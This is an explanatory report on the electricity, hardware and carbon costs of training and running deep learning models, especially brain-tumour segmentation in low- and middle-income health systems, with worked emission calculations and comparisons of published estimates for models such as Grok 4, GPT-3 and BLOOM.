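# Energy and carbon costs of deep learning, and how they limit its use in poorer health systems

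## What deep learning consumes and who bears the cost

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence behind chatbots, speech recognition and much of the software that reads medical scans. To train a deep learning program, a computer works through examples and adjusts a very large set of numbers until the program's answers come close to the right ones. Training takes special chips and a good deal of electricity, and it adds to climate change where that electricity comes from coal or gas.

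The cost of deep learning matters particularly to health workers in poorer countries. Williams, Hornung and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Learning and its Application for Healthcare Delivery*, argued that AI may improve care or make it cheaper in rich countries, whereas in poor countries it could do some of the work of specialists they lack. They cite an estimate that Uganda had 20 dermatologists for 44 million people.

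These places are usually called low- and middle-income countries, the World Bank's term for every country below its high-income threshold. The Bank sorts countries by gross national income per head and updates its thresholds each July. According to Our World in Data's *World Bank income groups* (2026), a country now counts as high-income above $14,375 a head and as low-income at $1,175 or less. The term therefore covers both Viet Nam and the Philippines, which moved into the upper-middle group in July 2026 according to the World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026), and countries whose income per head is about a quarter of theirs or less.

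### Models, chips and units

A deep learning model is a network of simple arithmetical units called neurons. Each neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and puts the sum through a simple non-linear function. The neurons form layers, and the output of one layer is the input of the next. Williams and colleagues explain that in an image model, the early layers pick out corners, lines and changes of colour, and later layers combine these into larger shapes. The computer has to find the weights itself, and a model may have from a hundred thousand to several hundred billion of them.

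Training is the search for those weights. The computer runs an example through the network, compares the output with the correct answer, calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this with other examples, often many thousands of times. Inference happens when someone gives the finished model a new scan or a new question. The weights no longer change, so a single inference uses a tiny fraction of the energy that training did. But inference continues for as long as people use the model, and Kocak, Ponsiglione and colleagues (2025) note in *Radiology AI and sustainability paradox* that its total energy use often overtakes that of training.

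Both consist mostly of multiplication and addition, which engineers count in floating-point operations. A floating-point number is a computer's version of scientific notation, with a fixed number of digits and an exponent that places the point. The EU's AI Act, as worded on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, counts "any mathematical operation or assignment" on such numbers. The very small network in *Toward reliable computer-aided brain tumor diagnosis*, with 107,076 weights, needs about 0.88 billion of these operations to process one image.

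An ordinary processor, or CPU, does relatively few calculations at a time. A graphics processing unit, or GPU, has thousands of small arithmetic circuits that work side by side. Manufacturers first designed GPUs to colour the many points of a screen at once, but they also suit neural networks, because most of the calculations inside one layer do not depend on one another. In the tests in *Interactive 3D segmentation for primary gross tumor volume in oropharyngeal cancer*, a standard network for outlining throat tumours took 0.08 seconds per scan on a consumer GPU and 1.63 seconds on a desktop CPU, about twenty times as long. The difference hardly matters for one patient, but if training slowed down by the same factor, a five-day run would take more than three months.

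The number of operations is an unreliable guide to speed. Nguyen and Hy (2026), in *Efficient Deep Learning for Medical Imaging*, point out that on small devices the running time often depends more on fetching numbers from memory than on calculating with them. Electricity use depends on how much power the machine draws and for how long. A watt measures the rate at which a device uses energy, and a kilowatt-hour (kWh) is the energy a 1,000-watt device uses in one hour. A computer drawing 250 watts uses one kilowatt-hour in four hours. Researchers often give the size of a training run in GPU-hours (one GPU working for one hour) and the energy of the very largest runs in gigawatt-hours (one million kWh each).

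### A tumour-outlining model from first trials to daily use

Gliomas are among the most common tumours that start in the brain. Doctors need a glioma's outline, traced through a stack of MRI images, to plan treatment and see whether the tumour is growing. *Training Beyond Convergence* (Barakat, Salah and colleagues, 2026) reports that tracing by hand often takes an expert over an hour per patient, and that the results can vary a lot between experts. Software developers have worked on the task since 2012 through the Brain Tumor Segmentation Challenge (BraTS), a contest whose organisers supply scans with experts' outlines.

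Before training a final model, developers try out different network designs and settings, and each trial means training a candidate at least part of the way. Selvan, Bhagwat and colleagues (2022), in *Carbon Footprint of Selecting and Training Deep Learning Models*, hold that this selection phase uses more resources than training or using the final model, although published papers mostly leave it out. They present this as something any practitioner would agree with and did not measure it separately. They did estimate the time and energy needed to run nnU-Net, free software that picks many of the settings automatically, on 484 brain scans using a desktop computer with one GPU. The software trains five times, each time holding back a different fifth of the scans for checking. Extrapolating from shortened runs, they put the whole job at 368 hours and 66.1 kWh, an average draw of about 180 watts.

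A team at this stage needs a good GPU, about two weeks of steady power and an internet connection that can transfer a large set of scans. It also needs someone who can set up the trials and judge the results. Before any of that, it needs radiologists with time to draw the outlines the model learns from.

The next step is to train the chosen design on scans like those of the patients it will serve. Barakat and colleagues wanted a model for sub-Saharan Africa, where scans tend to have lower resolution than the rich-country scans most developers use. They trained nnU-Net on 55 African cases with a single data-centre GPU. A short run took six hours, and a run with 17 times as many training rounds took about five days. They measured accuracy with the Dice score, which goes from 0 for no overlap with the expert's outline to 1 for a perfect match. The long run raised the score for two inner regions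 of the tumour from just under 0.87 to 0.90, but made no difference for the tumour as a whole. Whether that gain is worth the extra GPU time depends on who is paying. Barakat and colleagues thank the Digital Research Alliance of Canada and a University of Washington programme with Microsoft for the computing, which the organisers of a summer school had secured.

With transfer learning, a developer takes weights someone else has already trained and adapts them to a new task instead of training from scratch. Williams and colleagues took a network trained on a general collection of images and adapted it to spot pneumonia in children's chest X-rays. It was right 89% of the time when adapted using 50 X-rays of pneumonia and 50 normal ones, and 92% of the time with 1,000 of each. They meant this as an illustration, not a clinical tool.

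A hospital can also skip selection and training by downloading a finished model. Kofler, Rosier and colleagues (2025) describe a free package in *BraTS orchestrator* that runs the winning entries from recent BraTS contests, including models for African scans. They built it because hospitals had made little use of those entries. They attribute this partly to technical obstacles: someone has to convert the hospital's images to the right format, align them and remove the skull before a model can read them, and the tools for these steps do not work well together.

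Installing a model in a hospital can require custom software and a lot of GPU memory. *Clinical implementation of artificial intelligence in neuroradiology* (Aboian, Bousabarah and colleagues, 2022) describes adding a tumour-outlining model to the image archive that radiologists at Yale New Haven Health already used, where it appeared as a button on their usual screen. The team wrote software to fetch each scan, prepare it, send it to the model and return the outline, and had to secure the whole process against misuse. The model ran on one GPU, whose 24 gigabytes of memory were too little for full-resolution scans, so the team reduced the resolution in one direction. The average Dice score was 0.90 on contest scans and 0.81 on 73 of the hospital's own cases, some of which were blurred because the patient had moved.

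A drop of that size is a good reason to test any model locally before relying on it. In *Validation of open-source deep learning segmentation tools for automated glioma volumetry*, Slachta, Halaj and colleagues (2026) recommend such testing at every site and add that installing free tools takes technical expertise. Commercial products are certified and fit more easily into hospital systems, but they are often expensive. A hospital without a GPU can rent one over the internet, as the developers of a prostate biopsy tool did in *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool*. Their rented machine took up to a minute per slide, or 12 to 18 minutes for a typical patient. A laboratory that rents doesn't have to buy a GPU, but it depends on its internet connection, the rental price and the rules on sending patient data elsewhere.

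Daily use takes little computing. At Yale, producing an outline took 2.33 seconds on average. The model ran for 0.52 seconds of that, and most of the rest was spent preparing the images. A radiologist then checks and corrects the outline. Slachta and colleagues report that outlining a tumour at their hospital in Olomouc, Czechia, took about 45 minutes with older, partly manual software and now takes about 3, though they attribute some of the gain to more practised staff. The computer has to be on and working whenever a scan comes in, and somebody has to repair it when it fails.

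### Hardware, electricity and carbon

These stages create three separate costs, and different people bear them. Whoever buys or rents the hardware pays for it. A purchased GPU costs the same whether it handles two scans a day or two thousand, so the cost per patient is highest in a small clinic. Renting replaces the upfront cost with an hourly charge.

Whoever runs the machine pays for the electricity, and the bill grows with use. Cloud customers pay it as part of their rent. For a small medical model, the bill can be trivial. At an illustrative price of 20 US cents per kilowatt-hour, the 66.1 kWh in Selvan and colleagues' estimate would cost about $13, a small fraction of the GPU's price. Where the grid is unreliable, getting electricity may be a bigger problem than paying for it.

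Bills seldom include the emissions from deep learning. Researchers report these in carbon dioxide equivalent, or CO2e, which IPBES's *carbon dioxide equivalent* entry defines as the amount of carbon dioxide that would have the same warming effect over a set period, usually 100 years. Emissions from the same amount of electricity can vary greatly with how a country generates it. Selvan and colleagues calculated that their brain-scan job would emit more than three times as much in Estonia as in Denmark. Making and disposing of the chips causes further emissions.

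Analysing one patient's scan with deep learning emits little carbon dioxide compared with the scan itself. In *The ecological footprint of medical AI*, Truhn, Müller-Franzes and Kather (2023) estimated that analysing one MRI examination emits about 0.5 grams, against 14.6 kilograms for the examination. Their figure for the analysis assumes a generous ten seconds on a modern GPU and excludes training the model.

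Greenhouse gases mix throughout the atmosphere, so emissions from computing harm people everywhere, though not equally. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, as reproduced in PreventionWeb's *Climate change 2023*, estimated that 3.3 to 3.6 billion people live in highly vulnerable conditions. Between 2010 and 2020, the death rate from floods, droughts and storms was 15 times as high in highly vulnerable regions as in the least vulnerable ones. WRI, an environmental research institute, lists South Asia and much of sub-Saharan Africa among the hotspots, partly because of poverty and poor access to healthcare. *Wealth Buys Protection in Climate Crisis* (Shah, 2026) reports a similar finding by the charity Oxfam, that the richest people cause a disproportionate share of the pollution while poorer communities suffer the worst of the floods, heatwaves and hunger. These figures do not isolate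 computing's contribution, but they do mean that a clinic that never runs a deep learning model may still serve patients harmed by emissions that came partly from other people's models.

A measure that reduces either the expense or the emissions of deep learning may not reduce the other. A donated GPU helps a hospital that cannot afford one, but does not reduce emissions from the electricity used to run it. Moving a training run from Estonia to Denmark cuts emissions but does not make the chips cheaper.

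These costs may keep poorer health systems from using deep learning. Nguyen and Hy write that many rural hospitals and facilities in low- and middle-income countries lack powerful GPUs, stable electricity or fast internet, and that demanding models therefore widen the gap between rich and poor institutions. Which cost matters most may depend on the stage, because a hospital that wants to train its own model faces a different obstacle from one that wants to run a finished model on a few scans a day.

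Researchers also disagree about how much responsibility they should take for deep learning's effect on the climate. Selvan and colleagues want developers of medical models to track their emissions and to compute where and when electricity is cleaner, and they raise the possibility of rationing. Truhn and colleagues consider the present footprint modest. They also favour more efficient models, but think doctors could achieve more by acting together, such as by moving their pension funds out of fossil fuels.

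## How energy use and emissions are calculated

To track the emissions of a training run, as Selvan and colleagues recommend, developers estimate how much electricity the run used and multiply that by the emissions from generating each kilowatt-hour. They cannot measure the emissions directly, because the gases come from power stations that may be hundreds of kilometres from the computer. Outsiders can make the same calculation for a company's model, but with more guesswork. Rottenberg, Feys and Van der Perre (2026) note in *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* that most research on the footprint of training relies on such estimates, because the exact power consumption of the GPUs is not public.

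### The formulas

The first formula gives the electricity:

energy (kWh) = GPU-hours × average power per GPU (kW) × allowance for other hardware × PUE

The second converts it to emissions:

emissions (kg CO2e) = energy (kWh) × carbon intensity (kg CO2e per kWh)

Developers can look up the GPU-hours in their own records. Eight GPUs running for 100 hours, for example, use 800 GPU-hours. Deciding which hours to include is harder, because a final training run usually follows many trial runs. Rottenberg and colleagues cite figures from Facebook's data centres in which experiments took 10% of the power used for AI, training 20% and inference 70%. On those proportions, counting only the final training would miss a third of the energy used in development.

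Many estimates of each GPU's power use the manufacturer's thermal design power (TDP), roughly the most the chip should draw under sustained load. Raza, Zarubiieva and colleagues (2026), in *Sustainable Open-Source AI Requires Tracking the Cumulative Footprint of Derivatives*, treat the TDP as an upper limit and assume 60% to 80% of it when they have no measurement. *A Checklist to assess the energy and carbon impacts of ML/AI applications* (2026) recommends adjusting for GPU utilisation, the fraction of the chip that is active during the run. This helps, but an idle GPU still draws some power, so halving utilisation does not halve electricity use.

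The allowance for other hardware covers the rest of the server (ordinary processors, memory, disks and fans) and the switches that connect servers. Some versions of the formula omit this allowance, including the one Raza and colleagues use, which applies the building's overheads directly to the GPU's power.

Calculations account for a data centre's overheads using power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the total energy the centre uses divided by the energy that reaches its computing equipment. With a PUE of 1.2, every kilowatt-hour of computing requires another 0.2 kWh for cooling, lighting and losses in the power supply. The lowest possible value is 1. The research institute Epoch AI gives US averages for 2023 of 1.14 in specialised AI data centres and 1.43 in data centres of all kinds.

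PUE is easy to count twice or forget. Rottenberg and colleagues reproduce a table listing the energy, PUE and carbon intensity of four large language models. For GPT-3, multiplying energy by carbon intensity gives 552 tonnes, which is the table's total after PUE. For BLOOM, the same multiplication gives 25 tonnes, which is the total before PUE. The energy column therefore seems to include the building's overheads for GPT-3 but not for BLOOM.

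If nobody has published the GPU-hours, an outsider can estimate emissions from the number of arithmetic operations, which depends on the size of the model and the amount of training. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) divides a GPU's power by its speed to get the energy per operation, then multiplies this by the number of operations, the PUE, the carbon intensity and a factor for the extra time that real runs take. The estimate covers only the finished, released model and leaves out the trials.

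### Two estimates for Grok 4

Grok 4 is a large language model that xAI released in 2025. Epoch AI estimated that training it took 246 million GPU-hours on H100s, Nvidia data-centre GPUs that each draw up to 0.7 kilowatts. At full power, the GPUs alone would have used 172 GWh. Epoch AI multiplied this by 2.03 to account for other hardware and by 1.2 for PUE, which gives 419 GWh. It then multiplied by 0.75, because the average draw during training is typically about three-quarters of the peak, and rounded the result from 315 GWh to 310.

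xAI trained the model at Colossus, its data centre in Memphis, which appears to have run mainly on gas turbines at the time. Epoch AI therefore used the carbon intensity of natural gas, 0.49 kg per kWh. That gives 154,000 tonnes, or about 150,000 in its rounded summary.

The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field from Stanford University's HAI institute, puts the same training run at 72,816 tonnes, less than half as much. According to its appendix, the team used the Machine Learning Emissions Calculator, a web tool that Lacoste, Luccioni and colleagues introduced in *Quantifying the Carbon Emissions of Machine Learning* (2019). For newer chips such as the H100, the team substituted the A100, an older GPU rated at 0.4 kilowatts.

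Stanford HAI's appendix does not list the inputs for each model, but the arithmetic strongly suggests them. Multiplying 246 million GPU-hours by 0.4 kW and 0.74 kg per kWh gives exactly 72,816 tonnes. The same power and carbon intensity also give the report's 59,200 tonnes for the earlier Grok 3, if that model took a round 200 million GPU-hours.

| Input | Epoch AI | Stanford HAI (reconstructed) |
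|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours | 246 million | 246 million |
| Average power per GPU | 0.525 kW (0.7 × 0.75) | 0.4 kW |
| Other hardware | × 2.03 | left out |
| PUE | × 1.2 | left out |
| Energy | 315 GWh | 98 GWh |
| Carbon intensity | 0.49 kg per kWh | 0.74 kg per kWh |
| Emissions | 154,000 tonnes | 72,816 tonnes |

If this reconstruction is right, the two estimates of energy use differ by a factor of 3.2, but the emissions figures are closer because the second estimate uses a higher carbon intensity. Emissions would be 233,000 tonnes using the larger energy figure and the higher carbon intensity, and 48,000 tonnes using the lower figure for each.

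Epoch AI's choices about supporting equipment and carbon intensity are easier to defend. Servers, switches and cooling use electricity, and Stanford HAI accounts for them elsewhere in the same report, where it multiplies the rated power of AI chips by about 2.5 to estimate the power capacity of data centres. For Grok 4, Stanford HAI also used the carbon intensity of a region chosen by where the development team was based, which may differ from that of the gas turbines in Memphis.

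Epoch AI may have allowed too much for the power used by other hardware, though. Richart, Paolini and colleagues (2026), in *Green 500*, measured the power of Kuma, a computing cluster at the Swiss university EPFL, while 320 H100s ran a demanding benchmark. The whole cluster, including its network and storage, drew 291.9 kilowatts, or 0.91 kilowatts per GPU. Epoch AI's factors imply 1.42 kilowatts per GPU at peak, before PUE. Replacing that figure with Kuma's, and changing nothing else, lowers the estimate for Grok 4's training to about 200 GWh and 99,000 tonnes of emissions. Kuma is much smaller than Colossus, and a larger cluster probably needs more network equipment per GPU, so the true figure could well lie between this estimate and Epoch AI's.

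The two estimates of GPU-hours are not independent, so comparing them does not test that number. Stanford HAI took its hours from Epoch AI's database or from developers' own papers. Epoch AI describes its figure as very uncertain because it relies on vague public statements from xAI and on an assumption about how much more computing Grok 4 took than Grok 3.

### What the tracking tools measure

Developers who run their own training can use software to estimate how much energy it uses. The Machine Learning Emissions Calculator is the simplest option because it needs no connection to the hardware. After a run finishes, the user enters the chip type, hours and location, and the calculator multiplies the chip's rated power by the time and the local carbon intensity, so it is useful for old or published runs. But its estimate is the same whether the chip was working hard or waiting for data, and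 it counted only the GPU when Selvan and colleagues compared tools in 2022.

Experiment-Impact-Tracker, Carbontracker and CodeCarbon instead run alongside the training program and use power readings from the chips. *Energy Efficiency of Training Neural Network Architectures* (2023) describes how CodeCarbon gets the GPU's consumption from Nvidia's Management Library, and the main processor's and memory's consumption from an Intel interface called RAPL. The software takes a reading at short intervals, multiplies the power by the time since the last reading and adds up the results. A GPU that draws 300 watts for ten seconds adds 3,000 joules to the total, a little under a thousandth of a kilowatt-hour.

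The three programs differ mostly in what they do with the readings. In Selvan and colleagues' comparison, Experiment-Impact-Tracker could fetch live carbon intensity for California, and Carbontracker could do so for Denmark and the United Kingdom. Carbontracker can also forecast the energy use of a full run from its first part, so a developer can abandon a design early if it would use too much energy. In Selvan and colleagues' test on a set of microscope images, the forecast after one training round was almost the same as the energy actually used over 1,000 rounds. They found that CodeCarbon was the best maintained of the tools and had the best charts.

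All three programs miss any energy use that they cannot read from a power sensor. This normally includes the fans, disks, room cooling and losses in the computer's power supply. Fischer (2025), in *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption*, adds that reading the sensors usually requires administrator rights and that specialised chips, such as those in small embedded computers, need adapted software.

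Fischer tested how much this matters by plugging a desktop computer with a powerful consumer GPU into an ordinary energy meter and pointing a camera at the meter's display. The computer ran 30 image classifiers for two minutes each and 20 language models for 15 minutes each, all three times, while CodeCarbon estimated the energy use. Fischer also made a fixed estimate from the 300 watts that the Machine Learning Emissions Calculator lists for the GPU.

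Both methods were wrong by up to about 40%. The fixed estimate was too high for small models and too low for large ones, the largest of which drew up to 534 watts. CodeCarbon's estimates rose with model size, as actual power did, but were always too low, often by more than 100 watts. Both methods had larger errors when the main processor did the work instead of the GPU, as it would in a clinic without a GPU. The tests covered only inference on a single machine, so the exact percentages may not apply to training or to other computers.

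An earlier paper, *How to estimate carbon footprint when training deep learning models?* (2023), compared programs' estimates of training energy with wattmeter readings on several machines. CodeCarbon's estimates were 80% to 102% of the wattmeter reading, Carbontracker's 64% to 85%, Eco2AI's 50% to 68%, and Experiment-Impact-Tracker's 13% to 63%. The 102% figure may not be exact because it came from a server whose meter took only one reading during the experiment.

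The text of that comparison describes the last two programs as reading higher than the meter, but its percentages show them reading lower. Its explanation fits the lower readings better, since both programs try to isolate the energy of a single task, whereas a wattmeter records everything the machine uses. On a shared server, a figure for one task may be what the user wants, but it leaves out the power the machine draws just by being on.

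Meters also have limits. Richart and colleagues measured an average of 274 kilowatts on Kuma using the power strips in the racks and, in a later test, 292 kilowatts using instruments on the main supply. They attribute the difference partly to fans and network equipment that the power strips did not measure, and partly to how the instruments sampled and averaged the power.

For a team with its own desktop computer, a plug-in meter is still the best check. Fischer notes that basic ones cost less than 10 euros. The meter includes the losses and fans that software misses, though not the room's air conditioning. Someone renting a GPU over the internet has to rely on software or the provider's figures instead.

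### Choosing the carbon intensity

Location usually makes the largest difference to emissions. *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the regional figures in Lacoste and colleagues' paper vary more than tenfold. Richart and colleagues used an average of 57 grams per kWh for Switzerland in 2025. Training Grok 4 with the same 315 GWh at that intensity would have emitted about 18,000 tonnes instead of 154,000.

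A country's figure also changes over time. Switzerland's average was 90 grams in 2024, and using that figure for 2025 would have overstated emissions by more than half. Richart and colleagues add that each year's average becomes available only in the following year.

Within a year, carbon intensity rises and falls with demand, sunshine and wind. During Selvan and colleagues' experiments in Denmark, live carbon intensity averaged about 266 grams per kWh, compared with an official yearly average of 193. The researchers suggest that coal plants were meeting extra winter demand. The live data came from one week in February 2022 and the yearly average from 2018, so the difference between them is not an exact measure of the seasonal effect.

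Live data can help a developer choose when to train. *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* cites research showing that moving jobs to cleaner hours reduces emissions, though how much depends on the region and the length of the job. A developer can delay a six-hour run until a windy night, but a five-day run will include both clean and dirty hours whenever it starts.

#### Average and marginal intensity

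Every grid figure so far has been an average, calculated by dividing total emissions by total electricity. A marginal figure covers only the emissions from power stations that increase their output when electricity use rises.

A grid's average and marginal carbon intensity can differ widely. Suppose a grid gets 80% of its electricity from dams with almost no emissions and 20% from gas at 490 grams per kWh. Its average intensity is about 98 grams per kWh. If the dams are already producing all they can, a new training job makes the gas plants burn more fuel, so the grid's marginal intensity is 490 grams per kWh, five times the average.

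The average figure suits a yearly account, in which all customers' shares should add up to the grid's total emissions. The marginal figure is better for deciding whether or when to run a job, because it estimates the emissions the job would add. It is harder to establish, though, because nobody can see directly which power station responded to a particular computer, and researchers have to infer this from how the whole grid behaves. The distinction hardly matters at Colossus if gas turbines supplied nearly all of its power.

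#### Location-based and market-based accounting

Companies can also choose whether to count the electricity that reached them or the electricity they paid for. Location-based accounting uses the carbon intensity of the grid where the computing took place. Market-based accounting reflects a company's contracts, including renewable energy certificates, which a generator can sell separately from the electricity.

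A data centre that uses 10 GWh from a grid emitting 490 grams per kWh has location-based emissions of 4,900 tonnes. If the owner buys certificates for 10 GWh of wind power, its market-based emissions may be zero, even though the computers and the grid supplying them have not changed.

Buying certificates may give wind and solar companies extra income, but it does not prove that anyone built a new wind farm or that the wind was blowing while the computers ran. Rottenberg and colleagues mention criticism of large technology companies on these grounds, including a report in The Guardian that emissions from data centres could be much higher than the companies state. A hospital that rents a GPU should check which method its provider uses to calculate emissions before comparing the provider's figure with its own.

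Some studies give both location-based and market-based figures, as *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware* (2025) does for five TPUs, Google's own AI chips. The location-based figure is more useful for comparing two models or two machines, since a company cannot change it just by buying certificates.

### Sharing out the emissions from making the hardware

The calculations so far cover operational emissions, which come from generating the electricity the hardware uses. Embodied emissions come from making, transporting and disposing of the hardware. Most of them occur before the first training run, so including them in the estimate for one job requires dividing them among all the jobs the hardware will ever do.

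The first step is to estimate the manufacturing emissions for each GPU. *DumpsterCluster* (2026), a study of running language models on second-hand GPUs, adds up three parts. For the chip, it multiplies the area of silicon by the emissions per unit of area, which depend on the manufacturing process. For the memory, it multiplies the capacity by a standard emissions factor. For the processor, case and other shared parts of the server, it divides their emissions by the number of GPUs in the server.

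Richart and colleagues used a database of IT equipment to estimate the total for Kuma at 387.2 tonnes, including the servers, network, storage and spare parts but not the building. They assumed that all 320 GPUs would work around the clock for six years, or about 16.8 million GPU-hours. Dividing the total by those hours gives 23 grams per GPU-hour.

That result depends heavily on how much the hardware is used and how long it is kept. If Kuma's GPUs stood idle half the time, the figure would be 46 grams per hour of use. If the university replaced them after four years instead of six, it would be about 35 grams, even with constant use. A small hospital that buys a GPU for two scans a day would have a far higher figure per hour of use than a busy university cluster.

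Electricity for hardware like Kuma's, by contrast, causes emissions of roughly 40 to 500 grams per GPU-hour, depending on the grid. Richart and colleagues put embodied emissions at 10% to 60% of that, although the lower end is nearer 5% by their own numbers. The share is therefore largest where the electricity is clean. At 23 grams per GPU-hour, embodied emissions would have added about 5,700 tonnes to Grok 4's training, less than 4% of the emissions from its electricity.

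Including embodied emissions can change the best power limit for a GPU. Limiting power can save electricity, but it makes jobs take longer and so use up more of the hardware's life. On Kuma, the most energy-efficient limit was 450 watts. When Richart and colleagues added embodied emissions and used the low carbon intensity of Swiss electricity, the best limit rose to 500 watts. With a carbon intensity of 400 grams per kWh, embodied emissions mattered much less.

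Estimates for Google's TPUs fall within the same range. *The ultimate carbon cost of a ChatGPT query* (2026) cites embodied emissions of 38 to 114 grams for every billion billion operations, and 316 to 929 grams from electricity under location-based accounting. On these figures, embodied emissions are about an eighth of those from electricity. Their share would be larger under market-based accounting, because certificates reduce the reported emissions from electricity but not those from manufacturing.

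Researchers also have to decide how to count trial runs and idle machines. *Measured from the feed* (2026), which estimates the footprint of AI video, counts training hardware by the GPU-hour, including hours spent on research and development. It counts the GPUs that serve users by the year, so a machine waiting for requests is still counted in full.

There is no settled rule for counting the embodied emissions of second-hand hardware, meaning those from its manufacture. *DumpsterCluster* gives a lower and an upper limit for its discarded GPUs. The lower limit is zero, assuming the first owner has already accounted for these emissions. The upper limit spreads the original emissions over the GPUs' longer total life and adds an adjustment for those that fail early. A clinic with donated equipment could report either limit, as long as it states which.

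### The largest sources of error

The table ranks the choices and mistakes by how much each can change the final carbon figure, largest first. A factor of 2 means the result could be double or half the correct value. The ranges come from the cases above, so another machine or grid could change the order of the lower rows.

| Choice or mistake | Possible effect | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Using the wrong location | more than 10 times | range of regional carbon intensities |
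| Using average instead of marginal intensity | about 5 times | the invented grid of dams and gas |
| Leaving out other hardware and PUE | 1.7 to 2.4 times | Kuma; the Grok 4 estimate |
| Relying on CodeCarbon without a meter | up to 1.7 times | a reading 40% too low |
| Using rated power as average power | 1.3 to 1.7 times | actual draw of 60% to 80% |
| Leaving out embodied emissions | up to 1.6 times | Kuma on clean electricity |
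| Using last year's carbon intensity | 1.6 times | Switzerland, 2024 and 2025 |
| Leaving out trial runs | 1.5 times or more | Facebook's data centres |
| Using a yearly average instead of live data | 1.4 times | Denmark |
| Assuming the wrong PUE | up to 1.3 times | US averages and individual data centres |

Two problems do not fit into the ranking. Market-based accounting can reduce the reported emissions from electricity to zero, so its effect cannot be expressed as a factor. An outsider's guess at a company's GPU-hours could be wrong by any amount, and a guess of twice the true number doubles the estimated emissions.

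Some errors also cancel out. Using a chip's rated power makes the estimate too high and ignoring the rest of the server makes it too low, so a calculation that does both may come close to the truth by luck. This is a reason to publish the inputs along with the total, so that other researchers can correct one input without starting again.

A hospital team training a model on its own computer avoids most of the large errors because it knows where the machine is and how long it ran, and can record the electricity with a cheap meter. The team still has to find a suitable carbon intensity for its grid and estimate how many years the computer will last. A team that rents computing power may not know the data centre's PUE or exact location. An outsider studying a commercial model may also have to guess the number of GPU-hours.

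## What large models have cost to train

The most famous estimate of a model's emissions is in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019). Working outside Google, the three researchers used the company's published paper to reconstruct its computing for a machine translation project. They estimated that the project had emitted 626,155 pounds of CO2e, or 284 tonnes, and put the lifetime emissions of an average car, including its fuel, at 126,000 pounds. Other writers soon turned the comparison into a claim that training one AI model emits as much as five cars.

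### The "five cars" estimate

Google's project was a neural architecture search, in which a program trains each of thousands of network designs for a while and keeps the best. Its aim was to improve the Transformer, the design behind most of today's language models. Strubell and colleagues also estimated that training a large Transformer without any search produced 192 pounds (87 kilograms) of emissions, about 3,300 times less than the search.

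Strubell and colleagues calculated the larger figure by scaling up the smaller one. Training a large Transformer takes 300,000 steps, each of which adjusts the weights once, and its developers reported that this took 84 hours on eight GPUs. Google's paper reported that the search took 979 million steps. At the same speed, eight GPUs would need 274,120 hours, or about 31 years. Strubell and colleagues multiplied those hours by the machine's power, a PUE of 1.58 and the average carbon intensity of US electricity.

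Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021) redid the calculation in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* and got 3.2 tonnes, one eighty-eighth of the original estimate. Most of them worked at Google, and they included everyone who had run the search. They had an interest in a low number, but they also had power measurements that Google had not published.

| Input | Original estimate | Recalculation | Reduction |
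|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained in each trial | large Transformer | smaller "base" Transformer | 2.3 times |
| Amount of text per step | 32,768 units | 4,096 units | 8 times |
| Chips | P100 GPUs | Google's TPU v2 | 3.3 times |
| PUE | 1.58 | 1.10 | 1.4 times |
| Carbon intensity | US average | Google's Georgia data centre | almost none |
| Emissions | 284 tonnes | 3.2 tonnes | 88 times |

The first two rows correct Strubell and colleagues' assumption that the search had trained full-size networks. Google had tested designs on small networks to save time. Patterson and colleagues concede that the details were scattered across several parts of Google's paper. Together, the two corrections reduce the estimate about 19-fold, to 15.2 tonnes.

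Strubell and colleagues deliberately assumed ordinary GPUs in an average American data centre, and 15.2 tonnes is still the better estimate for an organisation with that equipment. The lower figure of 3.2 tonnes applies to Google.

Strubell and colleagues also listed a second version of the search that would take 32,623 hours on a single TPU, close to the correct figure of 32,633 that Patterson and colleagues later used. But the 2019 paper gave no emissions for that version because Google had not said how much power the chip drew.

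The famous figure was far too high, but the rarely quoted estimate for ordinary training was about a third too low. Strubell and colleagues had estimated 189 watts per GPU, whereas Patterson and colleagues measured 296, including the GPU's share of the server. The higher figure raises the estimated emissions from training a large Transformer in an average US data centre from 87 to 136 kilograms.

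A search also differs from training because developers can reuse its result. Patterson and colleagues calculate that the improved design saved 48.5 tonnes of emissions when Google used it for a chatbot called Meena, about 15 times what the search had emitted. They compare the search to designing an efficient light bulb on a supercomputer, where nobody would add the supercomputer's energy use to that of every bulb sold.

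### Figures for language models since 2019

Later estimates are easier to check because some developers have published their energy use. In the table below, "measured" means the developer recorded the power of its chips during training. "Disclosed" means the developer published a figure but may have calculated it from rated power, and "estimated" means someone other than the developer supplied at least one of the main inputs. A megawatt-hour (MWh) is 1,000 kWh.

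| Model | Year | What the figure covers | Electricity | Emissions | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 2019 | final run | 86 MWh | 47 tonnes | measured |
| Meena | 2019 | final run | 232 MWh | 96 tonnes | measured |
| GShard-600B | 2020 | final run | 24 MWh | 5 tonnes | measured |
| Switch Transformer | 2020 | final run | 179 MWh | 72 tonnes | measured |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | final run | 1,287 MWh | 552 tonnes | power measured, carbon intensity estimated |
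| OPT | 2022 | final run | about 355 MWh | 82 tonnes | estimated |
| BLOOM | 2022 | final run | 433 MWh | 25 tonnes | disclosed |
| OLMo models up to 13 billion weights | 2025 | final runs and development | not listed | 493 tonnes | measured |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | final run | about 310,000 MWh | about 150,000 tonnes | estimated |
| Olmo 3 | 2026 | final runs | 1,947 MWh | 647 tonnes | measured |
| Olmo 3 | 2026 | whole project | about 12,300 MWh | 4,251 tonnes | mostly measured |

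The first five rows come from Patterson and colleagues. For the four Google models, the table gives location-based emissions, which don't deduct the clean energy Google bought. For GPT-3, OpenAI told the researchers how fast its GPUs had worked, that each drew 330 watts and that the data centre's PUE was 1.10. Dividing the number of operations, which OpenAI had already published, by the speed gives about 3.5 million GPU-hours, and multiplying that by the power and the PUE gives 1,287 MWh. The 552 tonnes are less certain, because Patterson and colleagues used the US average carbon intensity instead of a figure for the Microsoft data centre where the model was trained.

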